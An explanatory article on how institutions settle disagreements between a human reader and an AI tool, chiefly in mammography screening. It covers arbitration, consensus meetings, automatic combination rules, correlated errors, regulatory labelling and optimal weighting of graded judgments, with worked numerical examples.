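# Resolving disagreement between a committed human judgment and an AI output

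## The problem and the procedures used to settle it

When a person and an AI system judge the same case separately, they sometimes disagree, and an institution that uses both needs a procedure for deciding which answer stands. The problem comes up wherever people sort cases in bulk, such as when reading medical images, marking essays or searching documents for relevance. Researchers have studied it most closely in breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so they already had ways to settle disagreements before AI could be one of the readers.

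In a simple example from Aberdeen, hospital radiologists saw no cancer in a woman's mammogram, but an AI tool called Mia flagged it. The woman, Barbara, did have cancer. NHS Grampian was testing Mia on the mammograms of more than 10,000 women. According to the BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors*, Barbara was one of 11 women in the pilot whose cancers the tool flagged and doctors missed. In the University of Aberdeen's *More breast cancers detected in first evaluation of breast screening AI*, Barbara says doctors thought her tumour was too small for any human eye to pick up.

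At the time of reading, the hospital has only an expert opinion that the breast is normal and a software output indicating otherwise, and a tool that flags very small tumours will also flag some healthy tissue. Should the decision to bring the woman back for tests rest with the radiologist who has already looked, a different radiologist, a group of radiologists, or a rule written beforehand?

### Committed judgments and why independence matters

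A committed judgment is one that a person records before seeing the AI's output on the case. With yes-or-no answers, the judgment and the output can combine in four ways.

| Committed judgment | AI output | Kind of case | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Concordant negative | Both have missed a cancer |
| Normal | Suspicious | Discordant | The human has missed a cancer, or the AI flag is a false alarm |
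| Suspicious | Normal | Discordant | The AI has missed a cancer, or the human flag is a false alarm |
| Suspicious | Suspicious | Concordant positive | Both flags are false alarms |

In a discordant case, the human and the AI give different answers, and exactly one answer is wrong. The discordance rate is the share of all cases that are discordant.

This only works if neither answer has shaped the other. A radiologist who sees the AI's output first may go along with it, and their agreement then adds no information. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, measured this kind of copying between people. They used the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, meaning invited her back for further tests,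 the probability that the second reader also recalled her was 69.8% if the first decision was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. When the first reader had passed the mammogram, seeing the decision made no difference to the probability of recall (2.33% against 2.32%). Each time a second reader went along with a recall, the centre lost a disagreement it would otherwise have reviewed.

The effect on patients is less clear. Centres ultimately recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision (3.96% against 4.16%), and they found about as many cancers. But first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, so copying cannot explain the whole difference.

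*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 401,682 English women whose mammograms two readers assessed without seeing each other's decisions. The readers disagreed about 14,262 of the women (3.6%). The study counted a woman as having cancer if it was found at that screen, at the next one or in between. Pooling the study's tables gives a cancer rate of about 26% among women both readers wanted to recall, 4.8% among those only one reader wanted to recall, and 0.8% among those neither did. A recall decision by only one reader is therefore usually a false alarm, but the woman is about six times as likely to have cancer as one neither reader wanted to recall.

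Two readers who work separately can still miss many of the same cancers. On this long count, which includes tumours that may not have been visible at the first reading, each reader cleared a little under half of the women with cancer. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have cleared about 23% of these women, but both cleared 43%. Much of the case for pairing a person with an AI depends on the hope that the two will miss different cancers.

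### Measures of accuracy

One invented example is enough to explain the usual measures. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. The prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, is 1%. This is realistic because *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, an official English document, puts the number of cancers found at screening at around 9 per 1,000 women.

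A radiologist flags 80 of the 100 women with cancer and 396 of the 9,900 without it. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not flag, here 9,504 out of 9,900, or 96%. The positive predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged women who have cancer, here 80 out of 476, or about 17%. (Programmes also report the positive predictive value of recall, which counts only the women they invite back.) About five in six of this radiologist's flags are therefore false alarms, more because few of the women have cancer than because the radiologist lacks skill. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 800 correct flags and 360 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 69%.

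An AI system usually produces a score, and the operating threshold is the score above which a case counts as positive. At one threshold the AI might match the radiologist's totals of 80 cancers and 396 false alarms, though not necessarily in the same women. At a lower threshold it might flag 90 of the cancers and 990 of the healthy women, giving a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 8%. That is ten more cancers and 594 more false alarms. The radiologist will have cleared most of the additional women flagged, so lowering the threshold also creates several hundred new disagreements to settle.

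### Five procedures

Arbitration is review by one or more additional people whose decision settles the case. In the simplest version, a third reader looks at the images and decides alone. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* makes double reading mandatory in England and requires anyone arbitrating alone to be a consultant-level reader. Services may also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, typically to lower a high recall rate.

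A consensus meeting is a form of arbitration: a group that may include the original readers discusses the case and makes the final decision. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) describe the Norwegian procedure in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. The two radiologists first try to agree, and they consult a third only if they fail. An AI can also refer cases to a consensus meeting. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, a mammogram with an AI score above a preset level went to the meeting even if no radiologist had selected it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

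A mandatory second look returns a case to the person who made the committed judgment when the AI's output disagrees with it. That reader sees the AI's output, must re-examine the case before closing it, and makes the final decision to keep or change the first answer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on the PRAIM study, in which radiologists at 12 German sites worked with a safeguard of this sort.

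An override is a final human decision that goes against the AI's output. Under a logged override, the person may decide alone and without a compulsory re-examination, but the system records the decision and may require a reason. An auditor can question the decision later, but it has usually taken effect by then.

An automatic rule settles the case without anyone looking again. Believe-the-positive counts a case as positive if either the human or the AI calls it positive; believe-the-negative requires both to do so. Score averaging combines a graded human judgment and an AI score into one number. In effect, the people who chose the rule and the operating threshold decide the case. Human readers have also worked under a believe-the-positive rule. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on a Dutch screening series of 99,013 mammograms in which a flag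 from the second reader alone was enough for recall. The first reader's flags led to 2,928 recalls and 616 detected cancers, and the second reader's added 612 recalls and 82 cancers.

### What arbitration does between two human readers

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues at the University of Warwick, is the largest study of arbitration in practice. It uses a year of routine records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women for recall. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but with arbitration it was 4.08%. Compared with the first reader's decisions alone, the second reader and the arbitrators together produced 5,432 fewer recalls and found 627 more cancers, which only the second reader had flagged. These made up 8.9% of the 7,055 cancers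 the centres found.

The comparison makes arbitration look somewhat better than it was. If the first reader flagged a woman and the arbitrators sent her home, she had no further tests, so any cancer she had is missing from the 7,055. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* also reports the researchers' warning that someone reading alone might not read as a first reader in a team does. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of the extra cancers, against 22.0% of those that first readers flagged. The invasive tumours among the extra cancers were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm. These records cannot show whether small, low-grade cancers are ones that screening has usefully caught early or cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

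Arbitrators see only cases that at least one reader has flagged, so they can confirm or cancel a recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers passed. Sensitivity is therefore never higher than it would be if the programme recalled everyone with a flag. Arbitration improves specificity, but it misses any cancers among the women whose recalls it cancels.

Irish records suggest that arbitration can miss few cancers. Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues (2007), in *Arbitration and Consenus in a National Breast Screening Program*, followed 1,351 discordant cases from 128,569 screens. The arbitrators recalled 617 of these women, of whom 72 (about one in nine) had cancer, and returned 734 to routine screening, of whom nine (about one in 82) later proved to have it. Recalling all 734 to catch those nine would have raised the programme's recall rate from 4.4% to 5%.

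A later study by Nuala Healy and colleagues examined consensus meetings at one Dublin centre between 2010 and 2014. Discordant cases made up 1.3% of 187,333 screenings, and three to five radiologists discussed them at biweekly meetings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. Radiologists recalled 40% of the women discussed, who accounted for 9.4% of all the cancers diagnosed. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports that 2,565 women were discussed, with 108 cancers among those recalled and 12 more found at the original site of concern in a later screening round. There were also eight interval cancers (those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due), which may be an undercount because the centre documented them poorly.

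The results from Norway are less reassuring. Among 487,118 women screened, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal in 23% of the cancers that screening found. Women whom the consensus process dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had passed. Martiniussen and colleagues see this as a reason for more personalised follow-up. Most procedures discard the information that a dismissed flag still carries.

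Nobody has shown whether a lone arbitrator or a group resolves disagreements better. Among the 46 English centres in the trial that Cooper and colleagues drew on, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. In *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017) reviewed 26 papers and found no support for the common belief that groups miss fewer cancers. They did find accounts of one dominant reader outweighing the others in discussion, and of people shifting their judgment towards what they thought the group wanted to hear. The effect on recall is also unclear. In one experiment with test cases, groups referred 73.8% and lone arbitrators 52.7%, but an older study of actual screening found that groups had the lower recall rate.

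### What each kind of evidence can show

Replacing one of the two readers with an AI, or adding an AI alongside them, changes which cases are discordant and may change how people treat a disagreement. The effect of a given rule on sensitivity and specificity follows from the error rates of the human and the AI and the overlap between their errors, but those quantities have to be measured.

A replay study runs an AI on past cases and computes what a new procedure would have decided. It can include very many patients whose outcomes are already recorded. Its weakness is that no arbitrator ruled on the AI's flags at the time, so the investigator has to assume what one would have decided. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the Aberdeen evaluation of Mia, says more generally that studies on historical data have limited power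 to show how AI will affect practice.

Reader studies replace the assumption with the actual judgments of people, who assess selected cases under test conditions with no effect on patients. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They overruled false alarms from the AI, but also some of its flags on women whose cancers were found later. Readers may decide differently when a patient is waiting for the result.

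In experiments on revision, participants commit to an answer, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. The experimenter can count changes from wrong to right (beneficial) separately from changes from right to wrong (harmful). This design isolates the influence of the AI's answer better than any clinical record does, but the tasks and participants are often very different from those in a screening unit.

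Live deployments show what happens to actual patients and workloads, but the causes are harder to determine. The radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI, so the women screened with and without it may have differed in other ways. Missed cancers also take years to surface. Researchers can use records of overrides from ordinary work to see how often people go against an AI and what reasons they give, but to learn who was right, they have to go back and establish the truth of each case.

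## Theory: rules for combining two yes-or-no answers

An automatic rule decides only the cases where the human and the AI disagree, so its value depends on how many of those cases are truly positive. If the human and the AI make errors independently, the sensitivity and specificity of each are enough to calculate this.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. The human has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the AI has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.93. "Independent" here means independent given the truth. Among the positive cases, the AI is as likely to flag one that the human missed as one that the human flagged, and the same is true among the negative cases. Both therefore flag 100 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 of the positives, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

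| Human | AI | Positive cases | Negative cases | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 68 | 35 | 66% |
| Flags | Clears | 12 | 460 | 2.5% |
| Clears | Flags | 17 | 658 | 2.5% |
| Clears | Clears | 3 | 8,747 | 0.03% |

Before rounding, the two middle rows add up to about 1,148 cases where the two answers disagree, or 11.5% of the total, and only 29 of these cases are positive. In the English records of Quinn and colleagues, the two human readers disagreed far less often, on about 3.6% of women. One reason is that real readers tend to make the same mistakes.

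### Both rules under independent errors

Believe-the-positive misses a positive case only when both the human and the AI miss it, and clears a negative case only when both clear it. Believe-the-negative catches a positive case only when both catch it, and wrongly flags a negative case only when both flag it. Se stands for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, with the subscript h for the human and a for the AI.

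| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Believe-the-positive | 1 − (1 − Seₕ)(1 − Seₐ) | Spₕ × Spₐ |
| Believe-the-negative | Seₕ × Seₐ | 1 − (1 − Spₕ)(1 − Spₐ) |

In the example, believe-the-positive has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88.4%. It finds 17 more positives than the human alone but produces 658 more false alarms. Believe-the-negative has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 99.7%. It produces 460 fewer false alarms than the human alone but misses 12 more positives.

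Neither rule can beat both parties on both sensitivity and specificity. Believe-the-positive is at least as sensitive as the more sensitive party and at most as specific as the less specific one. Believe-the-negative has the same bounds with sensitivity and specificity swapped. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed positive does than a false alarm, which can't be determined from the error rates alone.

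### Shared errors

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but usually wrong, because faint tumours are harder for both the human and the AI to find. If half of the tumours are obvious and both always find them, while in the other half the human finds 60% and the AI 70%, independently, their overall sensitivities are still 80% and 85%. But they both miss 6% of the tumours (half of 0.4 × 0.3), rather than the 3% predicted by the formula for independent errors.

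Two covariance terms correct the formulas. The first, c₁, is the share of positive cases that both parties flag, minus Seₕ × Seₐ. The second, c₀, is the share of negative cases that both flag, minus the product of their false alarm rates. Both terms are zero under independence and positive when the parties tend to err on the same cases.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Believe-the-positive | 1 − (1 − Seₕ)(1 − Seₐ) − c₁ | Spₕ × Spₐ + c₀ |
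| Believe-the-negative | Seₕ × Seₐ + c₁ | 1 − (1 − Spₕ)(1 − Spₐ) − c₀ |

*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) analyses the same two rules, which it calls the "or" rule and the "and" rule, as ways to combine two imperfect tests into one reference standard. It also includes a component for dependence between the tests. This component can be positive or negative, depending on the covariances.

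A programme adopts believe-the-positive for its sensitivity, which c₁ reduces, or believe-the-negative for its specificity, which c₀ reduces. Under either rule, the loss on the other measure shrinks along with the gain, because the two answers disagree in fewer cases and the rule matters only when they disagree.

The overlap has an upper limit. In the example, c₁ cannot exceed 0.12, the value at which the AI finds every positive that the human finds, and c₀ cannot exceed 0.0465. When both are at their limits, believe-the-positive gives the same answers as the AI alone, and believe-the-negative gives the same answers as the human alone. When both are at half their limits, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 in each group, believe-the-positive has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90.7%. Its gain in sensitivity over the AI alone falls from 12 percentage points to 6. Believe-the-negative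 has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 97.3%, and the number of discordant cases falls to about 675.

Among the English women with cancer, both human readers cleared 43%, compared with the 23% expected if their readings were independent. The covariance is about 0.20, and the maximum is about 0.25. Tumours not yet visible at the reading probably inflate the figure. It also describes two people with similar training, so a programme has to measure the overlap for its own readers and software.

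The effect is harder to predict when a programme uses both rules at once, for example by recalling every woman with a very high AI score, clearing every woman with a very low one and leaving the rest to the human. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models such a combination. The paper calculates the combined false positive rate by adding the false positives from the two parts, subtracting those counted twice and dividing by the number of healthy patients. According to the paper, correlation has opposite effects on the two parts, as the signs in the table above suggest.

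### Adding an arbitrator

Suppose a third reader settles the 1,148 discordant cases with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. That reader flags 23.2 of the 29 positives and 112 of the 1,119 negatives. Adding the cases that both original parties flagged gives 91.2 positives found and 147 false alarms, for an overall sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 98.5%.

| Procedure | Independent errors: sensitivity / specificity | Errors halfway to full overlap: sensitivity / specificity |
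|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80.0% / 95.0% | 80.0% / 95.0% |
| AI alone | 85.0% / 93.0% | 85.0% / 93.0% |
| Believe-the-positive | 97.0% / 88.4% | 91.0% / 90.7% |
| Believe-the-negative | 68.0% / 99.7% | 74.0% / 97.3% |
| Arbitrator on discordant cases | 91.2% / 98.5% | 87.6% / 96.7% |

Unlike the automatic rules, arbitration here beats both the human and the AI on sensitivity and specificity, because the arbitrator looks at the case again and adds information. An arbitrator who tossed a coin would produce the average of the human's and the AI's results, a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94%, however strongly their errors were correlated. All of the improvement over that average comes from the arbitrator's ability to tell positives from negatives among the cases where the two disagree.

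The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed 0.80 and 0.90, and a reader's general record is a poor guide to these values because every discordant case is one that a competent reader or a good AI got wrong. But even if the arbitrator's sensitivity is only 0.60 and specificity only 0.70 on these cases, the full procedure reaches 85.4% sensitivity and 96.3% specificity under independent errors, which is better than either party alone.

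### Which disagreements to act on

A rule for discordant cases has to specify what to do when only the human flags the case and what to do when only the AI does, and the two actions can differ.

Suppose that missing a positive does R times as much harm as a false alarm. Take a group of cases in which a share q is positive. Acting on a case from this group (recalling the woman, say) does an expected harm of 1 − q, because the false alarms are the only errors. Clearing it does an expected harm of q × R. Acting is the better choice when

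q > 1 / (1 + R).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even share is 2.0%. In the example, both kinds of discordant case have a share of about 2.5%, which is above break-even, so believe-the-positive is the best fixed rule. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad, the break-even share rises to 4.8% and believe-the-negative is best.

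The two kinds of disagreement have nearly equal shares of positive cases only because of the numbers chosen. If the programme raises the AI's operating threshold so that its sensitivity falls to 0.78 and its specificity rises to 0.97, then 3.5% of the cases that only the human flags are positive, against 5.2% of those that only the AI flags. With R at 24, the break-even share is 4%, so the programme should act on flags raised only by the AI and dismiss those raised only by the human.

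This is the same as following the AI on every case. If answers that agree are left to stand, there are only four fixed rules: act on both kinds of lone flag, on neither, on the human's only, or on the AI's only. Under the last two, one party's answer never affects the outcome. A programme that calculates its shares may find that the best automatic rule ignores one of its readers. In that case, the reader is worth keeping only if disagreement triggers a further look at the case.

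Like the positive predictive value, the share of discordant cases that are actually positive rises with prevalence. At the original error rates and a prevalence of 10%, it is about 22% for either kind of discordant case. With R at 20, the better rule for the pair is then believe-the-positive, whereas in screening it was believe-the-negative.

This test is harder to apply to real records. Among English women whom only one reader wanted to recall, the cancer rate was 4.8%, which is the break-even share when R is about 20, but an earlier recall might not have found all of those cancers. Using a single value of R is also a simplification. In the records of Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the extra cancers found by second readers were smaller. If missing these does less harm on average, the break-even share should be higher for discordant cases than for others.

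An arbitrator helps by splitting the discordant cases into two groups with very different shares of positives. In the example, 17% of the cases the arbitrator flags are positive, compared with 0.6% of those the arbitrator dismisses. For any R between about 5 and 170, following the arbitrator does less harm than any of the four fixed rules, not counting the burden of 1,148 extra readings. The dismissed cases are still about 17 times as likely to be positive as those both parties cleared, a difference in the same direction as the Norwegian finding on interval cancers after dismissal.

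### The no-free-lunch theorem

The calculations so far assume we know the error rates and how much the errors overlap. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask which guarantees are possible without that knowledge.

Peng and colleagues assume that each party (an "agent") gives a calibrated probability that the case is positive, so that of all the cases to which an agent assigns 70%, exactly 70% are positive. An agent working alone calls a case positive when its probability is above one half. A collaboration strategy is any fixed function that takes the agents' probabilities and returns yes or no. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent. This requirement is very weak, but they prove that every strategy that meets it is "non-collaborative", meaning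 that it always follows the same agent, except possibly where another agent is completely certain.

Two invented clinics show why. In each, the human and the AI assign every case either 60% or 40%.

| Human's probability | AI's probability | Cases | Positives in clinic A | Positives in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40% | 60% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
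| 40% | 40% | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated in both clinics, and each is right 60% of the time. Believe-the-positive is right in 40% of cases in clinic A and 80% in clinic B, and the reverse is true of believe-the-negative. The clinics are contrived, but a manager could not use the probabilities to tell them apart. To choose a rule, the manager would need the outcomes of past cases, sorted by the combination of the two answers.

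Peng and colleagues' proof generalises this idea. If a strategy sometimes departs from each agent, they can construct a setting for each agent in which the strategy does no better than any agent and strictly worse than that one. Combining these settings produces one in which the strategy is worse than every agent. The result covers averaging the probabilities, following the more confident agent and taking a majority vote. It also covers arbitration, because a third reader who settles every disagreement between two others gives the same answers as a majority vote of three.

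The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds everywhere, but it does not show that combining answers usually fails. It leaves three options. First, an institution can use the exception for certainty by putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule it only on obvious errors. Strictly, the overruling party must be certain, since answers given with a calibrated 95% confidence may be right at a quite different rate among the cases where the other party disagrees. Second, the two parties may be independent, which is why juries and some machine learning methods benefit from majority votes, but Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on independence between a human and an algorithm. Third, an institution can learn the joint behaviour of the two parties from data, which in practice means keeping both answers and the eventual outcome for many cases.

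The theorem also measures accuracy as the share of cases decided correctly, so both types of error count equally. That would be a strange goal in screening, because clearing all 10,000 women in the example would be 99% accurate, compared with about 95% for the human reader.

### Second-reader labelling

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long experience with a one-sided rule. In June 1998, it approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker (FDA, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, 2018). Under the labelling for such older tools, the radiologist reads the images first and sees the marks afterwards. The approval file for a product called Second Look states that the marks appear "after the initial reading has been completed" (hosted by Innolitics, 2002).

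*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) describes the second half of the rule. The software does not mark every suspicious area, so radiologists must not disregard a finding of their own because it has no mark. They can add a finding that the software marked if they accept it on a second look. Used as labelled, the software can therefore only raise the reader's sensitivity and only lower their specificity.

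The rule protects cancers that a reader finds but the software doesn't mark. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, summarised by Nover and colleagues, radiologists alone found 41 of 49 cancers and the software marked 40. Using the software raised the number found by 19.5%, which matches eight more cancers. The nine it failed to mark must then have been among the radiologists' 41, and a reader who treated a missing mark as an all-clear would have missed them. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

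The rule leaves the reader's own false alarms in place. Suppose the reader in the 10,000-case example accepts 80% of the AI's correct lone flags and 10% of its false ones. (Experiments would have to show whether people revise this well.) Sensitivity is then 93.6% and specificity 94.3%. An equally good arbitrator who could also cancel the human's lone flags would miss 2.4 more positives and avoid 414 more false alarms.

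With a good AI, a missing mark is strong evidence that a case is negative. In the example, it lowers the chance that a case is positive, once the human has flagged it, from 14% to 2.5%. The older software gave weaker evidence because it marked many normal areas, and radiologists in the Freer and Ulissey study rejected 97.4% of its marks. If a tool had the AI's sensitivity but left only half of the healthy women unmarked, the chance of cancer in a flagged case with no mark would be 4.6%. The case for the rule therefore weakens as the software improves, though someone would still have to decide who may cancel a finding and on what grounds.

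The FDA treats the order of reading as a safety matter. Its 2018 proposal lists failure to follow the reading protocol as a form of misuse that "may lead to lower sensitivity", and its final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), requires the labelling to describe the protocol in detail. Second-reader use is no longer the only option. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes it from concurrent reading, in which the output is available at any time, and a recent mammography product, MammoScreen 4, is labelled for concurrent reading, according to Innolitics. A concurrent reader makes no committed judgment, so nobody can check afterwards whether a missing mark led the reader to dismiss a finding. In guidance on related lung, colon and chest software, the FDA suggests a more general warning that users should not rely solely on the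 output and should review all of the patient's images themselves.

### Taking the stricter verdict

Software engineers use a version of believe-the-positive with more than two outcomes. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call it the "Fail-Safe Union". In their example, a payment desk can release, hold or block a transfer. Coded rules check the amount and the account, a language model reads the stated purpose, and the strictest verdict applies.

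Handschuh and colleagues recommend the pattern only under three conditions, each of which corresponds to part of the theory. A wrongly strict outcome must do much less harm than a wrongly loose one, which makes the break-even share low. The sources must examine different things, so that their failures differ and the covariance is small. The cautious outcome must not be final. For example, a held payment goes to a person or a later step, which limits the harm of a false alarm. They advise against the pattern where both errors do about equal harm or where the strict outcome is itself dangerous, such as withholding an emergency call.

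They also cover a case the formulas leave out, in which the AI gives no answer. Under the strict version of the pattern, a failed call or an unreadable reply counts as "hold". An alternative falls back on the coded rules alone, for use when holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the problems the rules would miss. Treating a missing answer as agreement defeats the purpose of the check, but one system did so at a hackathon from which Handschuh and colleagues drew examples, recording a yes when it could not reach its AI judge.

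Handschuh and colleagues took figures from the files of competitors in the same hackathon, without rerunning the systems. Of 300 synthetic invoices that an agent should not have paid, the language model alone paid 178 and the coded checks alone paid 89. If those errors had been independent, the union would have paid about 53, but it paid none. In an earlier blind run on 600 such invoices, before the developers added further checks, the model paid 337, the checks 174 and the union 29, compared with the 98 expected if the errors were independent. The errors overlapped less than they would by chance, so their covariance was negative and the union made fewer errors than the simple formula predicts. The union added few false alarms, holding 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

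## Theory and tests: averaging and weighting graded judgments

A yes-or-no rule treats every flag as equally strong. Suppose a radiologist clears two women and the AI flags both. The first mammogram looked plainly normal to the radiologist, and its AI score was just above the operating threshold. The second had a faint shadow that the radiologist nearly flagged, and its AI score was close to the maximum. Believe-the-positive recalls both women and believe-the-negative recalls neither. A rule that uses the radiologist's degree of suspicion and the AI's score can recall the second woman without recalling the first.

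In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much this extra information improves accuracy. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. On the most distorted ones, combining one person's label with one network's label was right 63.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when the person's confidence was added, 70.7% when the network's scores were added instead, and 72.2% when both were added. On the least distorted photographs, adding both raised accuracy by less, from 89.5% to 92.7%.

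### Putting both judgments on one scale

A person's grades and an AI's scores usually have different ranges, so they have to be converted before anyone can average them. The simplest method stretches the AI's scores to fit the range of the human grades. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this for face recognition, where people and an algorithm judge whether two photographs show the same person:

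new score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here, s is the algorithm's score, and the other terms are the lowest and highest scores and human grades. If the scores run from 0.2 to 0.9 and people grade from −3 to +3, a score of 0.55 becomes 0. The method needs no record of who was right. But one extreme score can compress the others into a narrow range, and a +2 from the algorithm may be much stronger or weaker evidence than a +2 from a person.

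Calibration solves the second problem by using past cases with known outcomes. If 40 of 1,000 mammograms that a radiologist graded "probably normal" turned out to show cancer, that grade becomes a 4% probability of cancer. The same method converts AI scores into probabilities. A common technique, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The programme has to recalibrate whenever the software or the readers change.

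### The best weights

Suppose a radiologist and an AI both measure the width of a tumour in millimetres. Each is right on average, but single measurements have errors with standard deviations σₕ and σₐ. The correlation between the errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The final figure gives the radiologist a weight of w and the AI a weight of 1 − w. Its error is the same mixture of the two errors, so its error variance is

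V = w²σₕ² + (1 − w)²σₐ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₕσₐ.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The last term shows how much of this benefit disappears when the two err in the same direction. Setting the derivative of V with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the radiologist:

w* = (σₐ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ).

In the table, the AI's error is always 4 mm.

| Radiologist's error | Correlation | Error with equal weights | Best weight on radiologist | Error with best weights |
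|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.4 | 3.77 mm | 32% | 3.67 mm |
| 8 mm | 0.4 | 5.14 mm | 6% | 3.98 mm |
| 8 mm | 0 | 4.47 mm | 20% | 3.58 mm |
| 12 mm | 0.4 | 7.04 mm | 0% | 4.00 mm |
| 12 mm | 0 | 6.32 mm | 10% | 3.79 mm |

In the first row, the equal average has a variance of (25 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 14.25, below the AI's 16, so it beats both sources. In the second row, the variance is (64 + 16 + 25.6) / 4 = 26.4, above the AI's 16, so the programme would do better to use the AI alone. If k is the weaker source's error divided by the stronger's, equal weights beat the stronger source only when k² + 2ρk < 3. This means k must be below about 1.73 when the errors are uncorrelated, 1.38 when their correlation is 0.4, and 1.11 when it is 0.8.

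Using a weight of w instead of w* adds (w − w*)² × D to the variance, where D is the variance of the gap between the two measurements. A poor choice of weights therefore adds the most variance when the two sources often disagree widely. In the first row, equal weights add only 0.8 to a minimum of 13.4, so estimating better weights is hardly worthwhile. In the second row, they add 10.6 to a minimum of 15.8.

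The best weight on the weaker source is zero when the correlation ρ equals the stronger source's error divided by the weaker's. For the radiologist with an 8 mm error, that ratio is 0.5. At higher correlations the formula gives the weaker source a negative weight, because its measurement is then useful only for estimating the shared error and subtracting it.

With the best weights, the average can't be worse than either source, since w = 0 and w = 1 are among the options. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves more generally that access to an AI never hurts an ideal decision-maker, but helps less if the AI's information overlaps with the person's or if the person is more expert. In practice, somebody has to estimate the errors and their correlation. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar model but treats the AI's quality as uncertain,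 and examines when a combination helps at every plausible level of quality.

### When constant weights cannot win

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a combination with constant weights can never beat the better party. This is compatible with the first row of the table because they average the parties' losses rather than the judgments themselves. They divide cases into types, give each party a loss rate (its average error) for each type, and assume that the combined loss for each type lies between the two parties' losses. With constant weights, the overall loss is a weighted average of the two parties' overall losses, so it cannot be lower than the smaller one.

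That assumption excludes cases where the two errors offset each other. If a radiologist measures a 20 mm tumour as 24 mm and the AI measures it as 17 mm, the midpoint of 20.5 mm is closer to the true width than either measurement. The theorem does apply to procedures that pick one of the two answers, such as having a supervisor side with the radiologist in a fixed share of disputes regardless of the case.

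For such procedures to be more accurate than either party alone, the weights must vary with the type of case. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. Two types of patient are equally common. The doctors are off by 1.15 grades on the first type and 0.35 on the second, and the algorithm by 0.2 and 0.8. Giving the doctors a weight of 25% on the first type and 75% on the second reduces the average error to 0.45, below the algorithm's 0.5. If one party were at least as accurate as the other on both types, no weights would bring the average error below that party's own.

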